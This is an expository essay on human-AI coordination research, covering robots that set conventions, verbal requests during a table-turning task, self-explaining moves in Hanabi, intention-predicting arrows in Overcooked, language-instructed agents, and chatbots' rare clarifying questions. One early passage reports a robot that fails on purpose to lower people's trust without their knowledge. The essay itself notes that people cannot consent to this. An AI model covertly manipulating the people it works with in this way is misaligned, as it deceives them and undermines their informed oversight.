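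These people had learned a convention that nobody meant to teach them. The researchers had reset the robot's belief between the tasks, so it began the second task as if it and the person had not agreed on anything.

A robot can also teach people on purpose. In the table-clearing task from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), people have no reason to move a bin out of the robot's way until they have seen the robot knock it down. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) sometimes fails intentionally to stop people from trusting it more than is good for the team. People who don't know that a failure was deliberate can't agree to being taught this way, even though it may well improve the team's results.

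### "Let's rotate the table clockwise"

Talking is a more direct way to propose a plan. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, let the robot speak during the table task. It kept a separate estimate of how likely the person was to follow a spoken request, and it still yielded to people who refused. The study had 151 participants:

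| What the robot could do | People who switched |
|---|---|
| Turn the table only | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The request made people significantly more likely to switch than either alternative, and their trust ratings were equivalent to those for the silent robot. The claim to know best had no significant effect on switching compared with silence, and the researchers couldn't show that it preserved trust. Several people doubted the claim, and one commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, dropping the words "I think" didn't help significantly either.

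People's doubts were reasonable because they couldn't check whether the robot knew best. The robot never gave its actual reason, which was that it couldn't see the door when facing the other way. The researchers suggest having it explain this. An explanation would give people something to evaluate, and so a better basis for agreement than a bare request or a claim to expertise. The 100% result shows that people will follow a clear, harmless request, and they would have done so even if the robot had been wrong about the table.

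### A move that explains itself

Partners can sometimes coordinate on a new plan without words if one breaks the convention in a way the other can understand. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game about a tiger and a trampoline.

Alice is on a balcony and Bob stands below, next to a lever. The lever releases either a trampoline, which would let Alice land safely, or a tiger, which would eat Bob. Only Alice can see which it is. She first decides whether to jump. Bob sees her choice and then decides whether to pull the lever. If she jumps and no trampoline appears, the fall kills her.

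Under the safe convention, Alice stays put and Bob doesn't touch the lever. Neither gains by being the only one to change, so a planner like SPARTA never selects the jump for Alice. Learning by trial and error mostly fails too. One standard algorithm found the better plan in 2 of 20 runs, and another found it in none of 24.

But suppose Alice jumps. To respond correctly, Bob has to reason as follows:

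1. Alice knows what the lever releases.
2. She jumped on purpose, knowing that the fall would kill her unless he did something.
3. Jumping makes sense only if there is a trampoline and he pulls the lever.
4. She must be relying on him to work this out.

Hu and colleagues define a self-explaining deviation as a move by Alice and a response by Bob that together meet three conditions. The pair must do at least as well as the blueprint, given what Alice can see. Alice's move must be very unlikely under the blueprint, so that Bob notices it. Bob's response must depend only on her move and on what they both know, so that she can predict it.

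Their planning method, IMPROVISED, has both partners calculate the same pair of moves. In its simplest form, they choose

$$(a_1^*, a_2^*) = \arg\max_{a_1, a_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_1 \sim b}\,\max\big[q(s_1, a_1, a_2),\; q(s_1)\big].$$

Here $b$ is their shared belief about what Alice might be seeing, and $s_1$ is one possibility. The term $q(s_1, a_1, a_2)$ is the expected score if they make the two moves and then return to the blueprint, and $q(s_1)$ is the score if they never leave the blueprint. The inner maximum is there because Alice will deviate only when she sees that it helps. In the experiment, a trampoline was present one time in ten and a safe landing earned 1 point, so jumping and pulling raised the average score from 0 to 0.1.

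With a human partner, the second step is the weak one. Suppose Alice would jump by mistake 1% of the time when there is a tiger. If she would always jump for a trampoline, her jump means that there is a trampoline with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 92\%.$$

If she would think of this trick only 5% of the time, the probability is 36%, and Bob should probably leave the lever alone. So Bob needs to know both how careful Alice is and how inventive she is.

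Expert Hanabi players use such a move, called the finesse. The first player hints that a card in the third player's hand is ready to play, although another card must be played first. The second player realises that the hint would be a disaster unless their own newest card is the missing one, and plays that card without having seen it. In 200 positions suited to a finesse, two versions of IMPROVISED made the move 51 and 62 times, compared with 15 for SPARTA. In full games, the method raised the average score from 17.8 to 23.54. The blueprint imitated human players, but every player in these tests was a program using the same method.

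The researchers' real-life example is an emergency call in which someone pretends to order a pizza because their abuser is listening. The dispatcher says it's the wrong number. The dispatcher catches on only after the caller insists there is a misunderstanding, and then begins asking questions the caller can answer safely. So even this deviation needs a second hint and some checking to be understood.

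### Arrows on the floor and rules on paper

Another option is to show people what the assistant is about to do. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to predict an *Overcooked* agent's next three actions, and showed the predictions on the screen as arrows and icons. They divided 87 people into groups that saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Everyone played with both a self-play agent and one trained by fictitious co-play.

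The real predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens, and people in those kitchens felt better able to tell what the agent would do. Random predictions didn't help. In the fifth kitchen, the work divided naturally and the cooks rarely crossed paths, so there was little to improve.

The game ran at five steps per second, so the arrows showed only the next 0.6 seconds. That is long enough for a person to step out of the way but not to discuss who should fetch the onions. The predictions were right 60% to 87% of the time when the agents played with people. In eight of ten combinations of agent and kitchen, they were less accurate than in tests with other programs. The network only has to predict the agent, but this is evidently harder when the agent is playing with a person.

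The arrows helped people adapt to the agent, as they had already learned to do with the self-play agents in 2019. But the agent's policy did not depend on the arrows, and people could not use them to object to its route.

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, put the whole convention into words. One of their Hanabi instructions tells the agent to play the specific cards that its partner identifies by colour. Before training, a language model reads the instruction and judges, for each kind of move by the partner, which replies would fit. The agent then learns by self-play, choosing the action

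$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \big[Q(a') + \lambda \ln p(a')\big],$$

apart from some random exploration. $Q(a')$ is the expected score and $p(a')$ is higher for replies that fit the instruction. This resembles the way piKL stays close to human play, except that the habits come from a sentence instead of recorded games. A second instruction swaps the roles of colours and ranks.

Ten people each played three games. They averaged 9.80 points with an ordinary agent, 7.80 with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and 18.70 with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The teams lost all their lives in five, six and one of the ten games. Ten games per condition is a small test, but the difference is large. It came from telling people the convention rather than from making the agent a better player.

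The people in this test read the convention but didn't choose it, because the researchers had fixed each instruction before training. Adding the language model's preferences to a finished agent brought little improvement, so a person who disliked the convention would have needed a newly trained agent. Disclosing the human's or partner's conventions to the assistant can also help, as when Claude's Hanabi program improved after Claude read the rules that the program's partner followed.

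### How chatbots check that they have understood

A chatbot can change its plan mid-conversation without retraining, so agreement should be easier to reach. Linguists call establishing shared understanding "grounding". People do it by acknowledging what they heard, asking what someone meant, asking follow-up questions and correcting misunderstandings.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations between people and had language models write the expert's next message at each point. The experts were teachers, emotional supporters and people asking for donations. On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of three grounding acts than the messages people had written. The percentages for emotional support were:

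| Type of message | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to do more grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 | 42.3 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Request for clarification | 3.1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The prompt made GPT-3.5 ask far more follow-up questions than people did, and often at different points in the conversation.

Part of the cause seems to be preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters or another model favoured. In one widely used dataset, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained a small open model on these preferences, its use of grounding became less and less like people's.

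These results are for models from 2023 and come from imagined next messages, not real conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6% of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did.

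Human assistants in a set of booking conversations also clarified in only 2% of their turns. But the people making bookings corrected a misunderstanding in 3% of their turns, while the chatbots' users reportedly did so in 18%. (The 18% may be an error, because the paper also describes a 10.7% rate of restarted sessions as higher than the rate of repair.) The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because booking a table needs less interpretation than much of what people ask chatbots.

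Corrections and rephrased requests also tended to follow one another. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's turn would be one of these was 12% at the start and 30% after another such turn. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but differences in how hard the requests were would produce the same pattern.

They then built a test from 1,740 real opening messages, sorted by whether the assistant should clarify, follow up or just answer. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models were right 96% of the time when a plain answer was enough and 2% of the time when it wasn't. A small model reached 54% when a second network predicted which messages would cause trouble and signalled when it should ask. A similar network had chosen the test messages, which probably favoured this method. None of these models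 is current, and assistants trained with simulated users have since learned to ask more.

### The price of asking

Even when the person is sure to reply, a question isn't always worth asking. It depends on how much a wrong guess would cost. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs $L$ and a question costs $c$. Asking pays off if

$$(1 - p)\,L > c.$$

If the assistant guesses right 90% of the time and a wrong guess takes 30 seconds to correct, asking first saves an average of 3 seconds. That isn't worth it if the question takes 5 seconds to answer. But if the person wouldn't notice a wrong guess until they had lost an hour, the same question would save an average of six minutes.

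The assistant can often avoid the choice by stating its guess. For the function that splits a text file into words, it could write the code and add, "I've kept the punctuation. Tell me if you'd rather remove it." The person spends a second or two reading this and has a proposal they can reject. Stating a guess works less well for a robot that has already started turning the table, or for any action that is hard to undo.

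Some drawbacks of asking are easy to overlook. Both studies led by Shaikh warn that questions can draw out private information that the assistant doesn't need. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also raises the concern that answering a clarifying question may make people feel understood and so less inclined to check the result. Suppose that, without a question, 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong and people miss 40% of the errors, so 4% of answers cause harm. If a question halves the number of wrong answers but people then miss 80% of the errors, 4% of answers still cause harm, and people have made the extra effort of answering the question.
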